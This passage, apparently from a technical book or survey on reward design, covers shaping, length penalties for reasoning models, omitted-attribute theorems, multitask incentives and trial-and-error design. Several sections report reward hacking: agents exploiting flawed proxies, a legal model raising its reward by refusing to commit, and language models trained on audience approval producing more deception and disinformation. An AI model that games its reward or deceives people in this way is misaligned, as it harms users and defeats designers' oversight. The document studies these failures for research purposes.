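| None (random movement) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Weights tuned for the Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Weights tuned for Windy | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded weights | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best agent that goes round the obstacle | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The rounded weights reached 99% of the best result for going round in the Dark Room and 97% in Windy, which is evidence against the idea that every environment needs its own carefully tuned reward. However, the bird and the designer's objective were the same in both worlds, and in each the bird had trouble modelling one small area that it could avoid. The weights transferred because they corrected a weakness that the agent had in both worlds. A designer might reuse such a correction across a robot's tasks while changing the part of the reward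 that describes the task.

Two small grids are weak evidence for that, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary. The correction could also do harm in other environments. If the only path to the food went through the dark room, a heavy penalty for model error might keep the bird from eating.

### Too little time to learn

An agent with good sensors may still not live long enough to learn the best policy. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

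The researchers tested 54,000 rewards. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 when the agent had just eaten, depending on whether one box or both were open. When the agent was hungry, the reward was −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 if a box was half open. The reward for opening a box was therefore still negative, but higher than for the alternatives. The agent learned the way to the boxes while they were still empty, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared. A reward that depended only on eating was the same on each of the first 10,000 steps, so it could not teach the agent to open boxes.

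Some rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but it then did not take the time to eat. Singh and colleagues note that a reward for eating would have been enough if the world had stayed the same and the agent had lived long enough to find the best policy.

The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg describes an agent with an endless supply of worms in one corner of its grid and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm to the pond uneaten, which took about 12,000 steps to learn.

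Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths, up to 50,000 steps. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and penalised eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have had too little time left to make up for the worms it had missed. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its own bait. When the reward had to rank fish above worms, as the designer did, fishing was worthwhile only from about 40,000 steps.

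The best reward also changed with the agent's settings. When Sorg made the agent take random actions more often, it was more likely to eat the bait by accident, so fishing became worthwhile only if the agent lived longer. A reward that suits a short life may be a bad choice if the designer later extends that life. For example, a robot hired for a weekend should perhaps stick to a simple routine, while one that will stay for ten years can spend its first month learning a better one.

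### How far ahead the agent can plan

To test limits on computation, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. They searched for the best reward at each depth, using the same terms for eating and recency as before.

At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever the reward was. At depth 8, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere in the grid, so no other reward could improve on a reward for eating. The gain from a different reward was largest at intermediate depths. If the bird can plan three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, no plan reaches it, so a bird rewarded only for eating chooses between plans at random. The recency term makes some of those plans better than others, and leads the bird through different squares until the worm comes within range.

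In some cases, a bird with the better reward did at least as well as a bird that was rewarded only for eating but planned two steps further ahead. The bird has five possible actions, so a planner that checked every sequence would examine 25 times as many sequences to look two steps further.

The researchers also used the *acrobot*, a standard test problem designed by others. It is a simulated two-part arm, like a gymnast on a bar, with a motor only at its middle joint. It has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The learner approximated the value of each action by dividing positions and speeds into bins. A reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1 beat the designer's reward of −1 per step at every bin resolution except the coarsest, and changing the reward often helped more than changing the resolution.

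### Potential-based shaping

Designers already had a way to add helpful rewards without changing what counts as the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, such as how close it is to the food. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

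$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Over $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best.

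Other bonuses can produce behaviour the designers didn't want. Sorg recounts a 1998 experiment in which the designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for travelling towards its goal. The bicycle went in circles until they added a penalty for travelling away from the goal. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the way to prevent this when future rewards aren't discounted is to make the extra rewards round any loop add up to zero.

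Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that shaping has the same effect on several common learning methods as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. The potential is therefore a hint that the learner gradually replaces with what it learns from experience. In the boxes experiment, such a hint would help only if it lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

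Shaping cannot help the bird that does not see its food. That bird plans indefinitely far ahead in a faulty model, where the potentials cancel just as they do in the real world. Shaping therefore changes the value of every plan from a given situation by the same amount, so the bird makes the same choices as before and stays stuck.

Shaping can permanently change the behaviour of an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, so Singh and colleagues go too far when they say that it cannot. If the agent's plans stop after $d$ steps, the term $\gamma^d\,\Phi(s_d)$ remains and differs from plan to plan. This term works like the score that a chess program gives to a position where it stops searching, and a good potential $\Phi$ can improve the agent's choices for as long as it acts. But Sorg found that the best rewards can do better than such scores, in tests that included the board game Othello,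 which has about $10^{28}$ possible positions.

### Finding the reward, and what small simulations can show

The boxes experiment was practical only because it was a simulation. Testing each of 54,000 rewards in a single life of 10,000 steps takes 540 million steps. A real robot taking one action per second would need 17 years to do this.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed a method that adjusts an agent's reward during a single life. The agent plans and acts with its current reward weights, and the method calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of the actions the agent took. When results are good by the designer's objective, the method moves the weights in the direction that makes the recent actions more likely. Starting from the designer's own reward, this increased the number of worms eaten by birds with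 short planning depths, but made no visible difference at depth 6. The method typically finds weights that are better than any similar ones, though very different weights might be better still.

The same researchers proved that a suitable reward can overcome an arbitrarily bad model, provided the designer can set a separate reward for every combination of observation and action. This result has limited practical use, because a designer who could set all those rewards correctly would already know what the agent should do in every situation and could program the behaviour directly.

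Designers can sometimes derive a reward from theory instead of searching for one. Sorg considered an agent that assigns probabilities to the worlds it might be in but can plan only for their average. He proved that the agent explores efficiently if it earns a bonus for visiting the places it is most uncertain about.

The simulations show that the designer's objective can be a poor training reward, which takes only one clear example to establish. They do not show how often this happens or how much large systems would gain from a different reward. The researchers built all of the worlds except the acrobot and Othello, mostly to expose a particular limit, and chose reward terms they expected to help with that limit.

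The problem does not necessarily disappear as systems become more powerful. The gain vanished when the bird could plan eight steps ahead, but only because the worm was never more than eight steps away. A large theorem prover still cannot search every possible proof, so it remains a bounded agent on hard problems. Its developers would have to test whether it would benefit from a different reward, as the bird did at intermediate planning depths.

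### A price on time and computation

The designer of the foraging bird did not care about novelty and rewarded it only to make up for a limit. Time and computation are different, because designers often want to save them for their own sake. The designer's objective can then include them at a price:

$$J = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{tokens}.$$

*Tokens* are the words and parts of words that a language model produces, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. For a robot, seconds could replace tokens.

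Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it uses 2,000 tokens on each, and 90% when it uses 10,000. If the reward is accuracy minus a penalty for every thousand tokens, short and long answers score the same at a penalty of 0.0125, because the extra 8,000 tokens raise accuracy by 0.10. At a penalty of 0.01, the short answers score 0.78 and the long ones 0.80. At 0.02, the short answers score 0.76 and the long ones 0.70. The designer can set the penalty by dividing the cost of a thousand tokens by the value of a correct answer. If a thousand tokens cost 1 cent and a correct answer is worth $2, the penalty is 0.005, and the longer answers are worth the money.

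Russell and Subramanian proved a similar rule for machines that choose between ready-made decision procedures. If procedure $i$ has quality $q_i$ and takes $t_i$ seconds, and each second reduces the value of the result by $c$, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. They add that a constant $c$ is only an approximation for fairly short times and small losses, because the loss from waiting cannot grow forever.

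A fixed penalty per second also cannot replace a deadline. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline at six seconds, the five-second procedure is best. It is still best if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, because it finishes in time half the time and averages 0.25, while the seven-second procedure finishes in time 30% of the time and averages 0.21. But no penalty per second makes the five-second procedure the single best choice. All three procedures yield 0.1 of quality per second, so they tie at a penalty of 0.1, the slowest is best at any lower penalty, and the fastest is best at any higher one.

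### Length penalties in reasoning models

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Their training usually rewards only the final result. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer then earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, so the reward does not discourage using more tokens than necessary.

The simplest remedy is to penalize length. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted 0.5 times the fraction of the maximum length that a response used, and gave no reward to responses that reached the limit. The penalty per token therefore depends on the limit. A thousand tokens reduce the reward by 0.125 when the maximum is 4,000 tokens, and by about 0.031 when it is 16,000. On a yes-or-no task about stories, the penalty balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well. Combining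 it with the paper's own method of shortening the reasoning produced the most accurate model in that comparison, which also used the fewest tokens.

How the penalty is spread over the steps of a solution also matters. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several versions on mathematics benchmarks. Spreading a total penalty evenly gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which spreads the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, about a quarter fewer. If the penalty is 0.0125 per thousand tokens, that saving is equivalent to a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. A fixed penalty for every step did much worse on hard problems such as those from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

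This is surprising at first, because the same penalty on tokens should suit both easy and hard problems. If $\lambda$ is the value the designer places on saving a thousand tokens, the model should keep working as long as another thousand would raise its chance of success by more than $\lambda$. It would then stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones.

But the model first has to learn what it can achieve by working longer. Early in training, it may fail a hard problem whether it writes 1,000 tokens or 10,000. With a penalty of 0.0125 per thousand tokens, those failures score −0.0125 and −0.125, so training favours the shorter attempt, and the model may never learn that a longer one could succeed. If so, the penalty that correctly describes the designer's objective works poorly as a training reward while the model is still learning, much as the reward for eating did for the bird.

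Several newer methods vary the length penalty in ways that would reduce this problem. One penalizes length only when the answer is correct, so all wrong answers score the same. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that work on Short-RL, a 2025 method, showed this can make training more stable, but says the reason was still an open question.

Another method is to penalize length less on harder problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Adaptive Length Penalty, which measures difficulty by having the model try each problem several times and counting the share of correct answers. If the penalty per token were proportional to that share, it would be seven times as large for a problem solved in seven of eight attempts as for one solved in only one. *APR* (2026) describes a third method, which sets the penalty according to how the model's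 accuracy compares with that of a reference model. This resembles the multiplier in the previous section, which rose or fell according to whether the robot was meeting its limit on care.

*APR* also warns that a penalty on total length can remove steps the solution needs, so researchers have tried to target particular kinds of text. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) splits the penalty between overall length and "reflection", where the model reconsiders its own working. Harder problems led to more reflection, but wrong solutions also contained too much of it, so a long answer does not necessarily mean the model is using its tokens well. A fixed penalty on reflection had little effect on problems with little to cut, so the method adjusts the penalty to each problem's complexity. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the penalty for each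 passage according to its role in the reasoning.

Developers can also limit tokens without penalizing their use in the reward. ThinkPrune lowers the token limit in stages during training, and s1 controls the length when the model is in use. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much accuracy to trade for fewer tokens, but the model gets no extra reward for finishing early on easy problems.

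All these methods penalize the reasoning a model writes out. In long pieces of writing, the text is also the product, and *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* suggests that a length penalty may be hard to balance there. A mathematician reading a proof may similarly want an explanatory paragraph that a per-token penalty would discourage.

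## What happens to aims the reward leaves out

Training can work against an aim with a weight of zero if that aim depends on time, money or computation that the rewarded aims could use instead. For example, a penalty on tokens can lead a model to drop an explanatory paragraph.

### Ten hours and two jobs

Suppose a household robot works ten hours a week, cleaning for $a$ hours and gardening for $b$ hours. Each extra hour on a job helps the owner less than the one before, so the designer's objective is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The training reward counts only $a$. The robot starts with one hour of cleaning and nine of gardening, and training gradually moves hours from gardening to cleaning.

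| Cleaning | Gardening | Training reward | Designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving the first four hours from the garden to the house helps the owner, because the house needed attention more than the garden did. After that, each hour moved hurts the garden more than it helps the house, and the last hour does more harm than the previous four combined. The training reward rises by 1 with every hour moved, so it does not show this harm. If a second robot looked after the garden, giving the garden zero weight would do no harm, because cleaning would take no time away from it.

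Giving gardening too little weight is much less harmful here than giving it none. If the reward were $2\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, the best split would be eight hours of cleaning and two of gardening, worth 4.24 to the owner. Even if cleaning had three times the weight it should, the robot would settle on nine hours of cleaning and one of gardening, which is as good for the owner as the split it started with.

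Small errors can do more damage in other settings. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward of $M$ for reaching its goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy mistakenly gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal as well, and the agent can average $M/20$ per step by staying there. If each trip to the goal took 100 steps, pursuing the goal would average only about $M/100$ per step, so training would favour never reaching it.

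### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such losses are certain. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, all of which the designer cares about, and a proxy that counts fewer than $L$ of them. They assume that:

- the designer's objective $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- a shared limit, $C(s) \le 0$, determines which states $s$ are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of it;
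- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it counts, and never changes;
- the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without end.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. In the example, this final state is ten hours of cleaning and none of gardening. The loss is limited because the garden cannot get fewer than zero hours.

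The main theorem gives two further conditions under which losses have no limit. First, for any standard $u$ the designer sets, the possible states that meet it must form a bounded set, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the designer below $u$, however low $u$ is.

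The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. From there, the robot can still lower the omitted attribute and raise a counted one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$ has. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end up in a state worth less than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy the robot can maximise while the state's value to the designer keeps returning to at least $u$.

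Diminishing returns are often enough to meet the first condition. Suppose the objective is $-2^{-a} - 2^{-b}$, where $a + b = 10$ and $b$ is a bank balance that can go into overdraft. The objective is about −0.06 when $(a, b)$ is (5, 5) and about −1 at (10, 0). It falls to about −32 at (15, −5) and −1,024 at (20, −10), so each further unit of overdraft roughly doubles the loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can total at most 100. Suppose the scores start at (1, 1, 7, 7), which add up to 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. As the system raises those two, the total could rise to 20, with each score at 5, and then fall to 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell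 say the example meets the conditions of their main theorem, but the total falls no further than 14.1. Because the limit is on squares, a negative score for well-being would use up resources instead of freeing them.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real training stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum. In the gardening example, stopping at any point before nine hours of cleaning leaves the owner better off than at the start. Stopping early gives less protection as systems get better at finding high-scoring behaviour.

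Aims don't always compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks *complements* when work on one makes the other easier, and *substitutes* when it makes the other harder. Wiping a worktop makes it both hygienic and presentable. A robot with idle hours could also clean more without neglecting the garden.

Some rewards reach a maximum. For example, a prover that earns 1 point when Lean accepts its proof gains nothing from further computation, though it may use a great deal beforehand. Many losses are also limited, since a vase can break only once. Injuries and debts can be much worse, so the theorem is more worrying for a robot that can spend on credit than for one that only dusts shelves.

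A weaker result holds even without a shared resource. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing reward, $R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{missing}}$. The trained policy falls short if some other action would gain more missing reward than it would lose in training reward. This shows only that a better policy exists, and it could be only slightly better.

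### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, and both require an objective with diminishing or constant returns. The first is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the counted attributes as the designer does. But the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, and it may achieve very little. With gardening fixed at nine hours, the robot has no time for more cleaning, so the owner's utility stays at 4.00 although 4.47 is possible.

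The second remedy is to update the proxy while the robot works. If the robot might ruin the garden to save one second of cleaning, the designer would have to switch it off immediately, so this remedy cannot guarantee any gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices attributes the proxy omits only as much as it must to improve the ones the proxy includes.

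The designer then rewards whichever aim currently raises the objective most per unit of the shared resource. At (1, 9), the rate is 0.5 for cleaning and 0.17 for gardening, so she rewards cleaning. At (5, 5), both rates are 0.22, and she stops. She has to know these rates and check before the robot has moved too many hours. Checking after every two hours moved would let her stop at the best split, but if she waited until nine had moved, the robot would have abandoned the garden. The robot also must not interfere with her changes. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in theory, but it needs the assumptions of both.

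When a reward model is trained on human judgements, repeatedly retraining it on new feedback slows the divergence from the true reward, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest rewarding many aims at once, which can include low impact, so that each limits the damage done in pursuit of the others. They acknowledge that designers would still have to put the aims on comparable scales to stop one from dominating, and that adding aims may not make behaviour easier to predict.

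### Why weaker rewards can be better

Economists met a similar problem when studying how to pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks an employer can measure and tasks it cannot. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

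Let task 1 be basic skills and task 2 be higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the best arrangement has the teacher doing some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast the teacher's cost of effort rises on each task, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. $r$ measures the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ measures the random error in the test.

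With a perfectly accurate test, $\sigma_1^2$ is zero and only the top line matters. Suppose $B_1$ is 1 and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5. The best bonus is 1 if thinking skills have no value, 0.5 if they are worth as much as basic skills, and zero if they are worth twice as much. The test measures basic skills perfectly in all three cases, so the bonus shrinks only because thinking skills, which nobody can measure, become more valuable. If the two tasks helped each other, $C_{12}$ would be negative and the bonus should be larger.

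A fixed wage can be the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If a careless job is worthless and both kinds of effort are equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into being on time. The result assumes that people are willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the customer asks.

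A network that starts from random behaviour has no such willingness, and it would learn nothing from a constant reward. The argument applies better to a language model that already behaves fairly well before reinforcement learning, because training it less hard on the measurable aim may preserve more of that behaviour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs, so that one worker has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest. The first worker can then have strong incentives because they have no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. This is an argument for narrow AI systems even if one system could do everything.

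In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this reasoning to AI. They argue that designers leave things out of rewards for much the same reasons that people leave things out of contracts. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and they cannot describe or verify some of those they do foresee. For example, it is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for letting other drivers in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may need to weaken the reward for speed so that an unreliable reward for cooperation can have an effect.

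Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare a robot rewarded for each box it moves across a room with a person paid to do the same. If a vase appears in the way, the person walks round it even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling guilty. The robot's reward gives it no reason to avoid the vase. They conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside the reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI again, in a setting where the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent.

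### Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on both the training reward and the true reward. With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

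In one traffic test, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the main road, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones kept it from merging. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the main road and no longer had to slow down, but the people in the waiting car could not continue their journey.

The epidemic reward included public health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low but risked public unrest.

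The glucose reward included health risk but not the cost of treatment, and larger networks gave more insulin. The extra insulin reduced risk but raised the total cost, based on prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but many patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk.

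Four of the nine rewards contained the right aims with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse results in larger networks. The other five used a different measure for an aim, left one out or monitored only part of the system, and four of these led to worse results in larger networks. This fits the gardening example, though nine rewards chosen by researchers are too few to establish a rule. One of the three weightings that seemed harmless, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

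The training reward and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it makes acceptable outputs rarer. A designer who checks only for correlation could therefore fail to notice that the reward leaves out an aim.

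### Language models that guess or refuse

In recent experiments with language models, the omitted aim is often admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model might gain by guessing but never by saying "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard reinforcement training could cut the rate at which models declined to answer mathematics problems that lacked necessary information by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their tendency to decline such problems, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

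Another remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence $q$ and subtracts a *Brier score*, the squared gap between $q$ and the result:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it always claims certainty, and 0.24 if it says 60%, which is the smallest possible loss. Training on correctness alone made the models' confidence less accurate, while training with the extra term improved it.

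*CalibraRL* (2026) tested what happens when a reward term has zero weight. Its reward has one term for confidence and another for declining to answer. The researchers set each weight to zero in turn, kept the data and other settings the same, and tested two models on three sets of questions. Removing either term lowered average precision and truthfulness.

A flawed reward can also make a model decline to answer too often. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward that the model could raise by refusing to commit to an answer. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy eventually fell on all 16 types of task. The figures for steps 15 to 45 come from only three checkpoints early in a 476-step run, so they do not establish how reward and accuracy changed over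 the whole run.

How much optimisation is too much depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated this exactly for an imaginary system with five possible outputs and an average true reward that started at 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, strengthening the optimisation first raised the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. A method that limited how far the system's behaviour could change ended at 0.60. But when the proxy overrated a worthless output that the system already produced half the time, the limited method reduced the true reward to about 0.04. Keeping a system close to its starting behaviour therefore helps little if the proxy rewards a fault the system already has.

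*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. It proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. A designer could then stop at the peak, but only if she could measure the true reward.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so the last figure could reflect a low starting rate. These behaviors appeared even when the researchers explicitly told the models to remain truthful, so the instruction did not make up for leaving truthfulness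 out of the training objective.

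## How designers set and check the weights

Including an aim in the reward protects it only if its weight is roughly right. Designers usually find a weight by trying one, watching what the robot does, and trying another.

### Trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then tested the practice on a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer's objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The training reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

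They trained one learning algorithm on 5,196 of these rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agent did on the designer's objective, then changed only the discount rate, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the algorithm often had a similar effect. With one reward, the DDQN algorithm kept the agent fed for about 232,000 of a possible million steps, while the A2C algorithm kept it fed for 107 steps. The simplest reward, 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, was the best of 107 candidates for two of the four algorithms.

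In a second study, 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Nearly all (97%) added hints to the plain reward, although every available algorithm could learn without them. The right behaviour was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when the food and water were close together, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

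People made these mistakes mainly because they scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This order looks sensible, but the agent could stand by the water and drink, collecting 0.3 repeatedly, while a trip to the food could end in a long walk back at −1 per step. The best policy was therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

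Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had *overfitted* their reward, meaning that they had abandoned one that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The test did not include each participant's own algorithm, and the submitted reward may have worked well with that one, so the harm appears only when somebody reuses the reward with a different algorithm. The evidence also comes from a single toy task.

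### The break-even check

Designers can work out some of what a reward implies before they train anything. Suppose a robot gets +1 for clearing the kitchen, −10 for breaking something instead, and 0 for staying idle. If the chance of a breakage is $p$, clearing the kitchen is worth more than staying idle when

$$(1 - p) - 10p > 0, \qquad \text{so } p < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

With a penalty of 10, a robot that breaks something one evening in twelve should therefore carry on, which means about 30 breakages a year. The owner can say whether she accepts that, even if the number 10 means nothing to her. If she would accept at most one breakage in a thousand evenings, the penalty should be 999.

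The reward for doing nothing also affects the break-even chance. If a dirty kitchen scores −0.5 points, that chance rises from 9.1% to 13.6%, although the penalty for breakages is the same. An owner who accepts no risk has no break-even point, so she needs a constraint instead of a weight.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this check on published rewards for self-driving cars. They had enough information for nine papers, in some cases after correspondence. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

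They then calculated how often a car could crash under each reward before staying parked scored better than driving. For example, if ten successful one-kilometre trips make up for one crash halfway through a trip, the limit is one crash every 10.5 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still have scored better than parking for a car that crashed at 2,000 times a rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

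Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty for collisions can teach a beginner never to leave the car park. To avoid this, they suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects the risk the designer is willing to accept.

The audit found other flaws. Of the 19 papers, 13 rewarded how the car drove as well as the results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The researchers also warn against counting an outcome twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider this acceptable when the designer is tuning hints kept separate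 from the objective, or when she changes her mind about what she wants after watching the car. The papers they examined are at least five years old, so the figures may not describe current practice.

The break-even check covers only the outcomes a designer thinks to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for situations in which a reward might fail and shows them to the designer, who then revises the reward. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In tests with simulated designers, choosing situations this way produced better rewards than choosing them at random or by apparent difficulty.

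### Learning the weights from people

An owner who can't say how many minutes a chipped plate is worth can usually say which of two evenings she preferred. As Drago and colleagues explain, programs that learn from such comparisons most commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring evening $A$ to evening $B$ depends on the difference between their values, $u(A)$ and $u(B)$:

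$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

If the values are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%.

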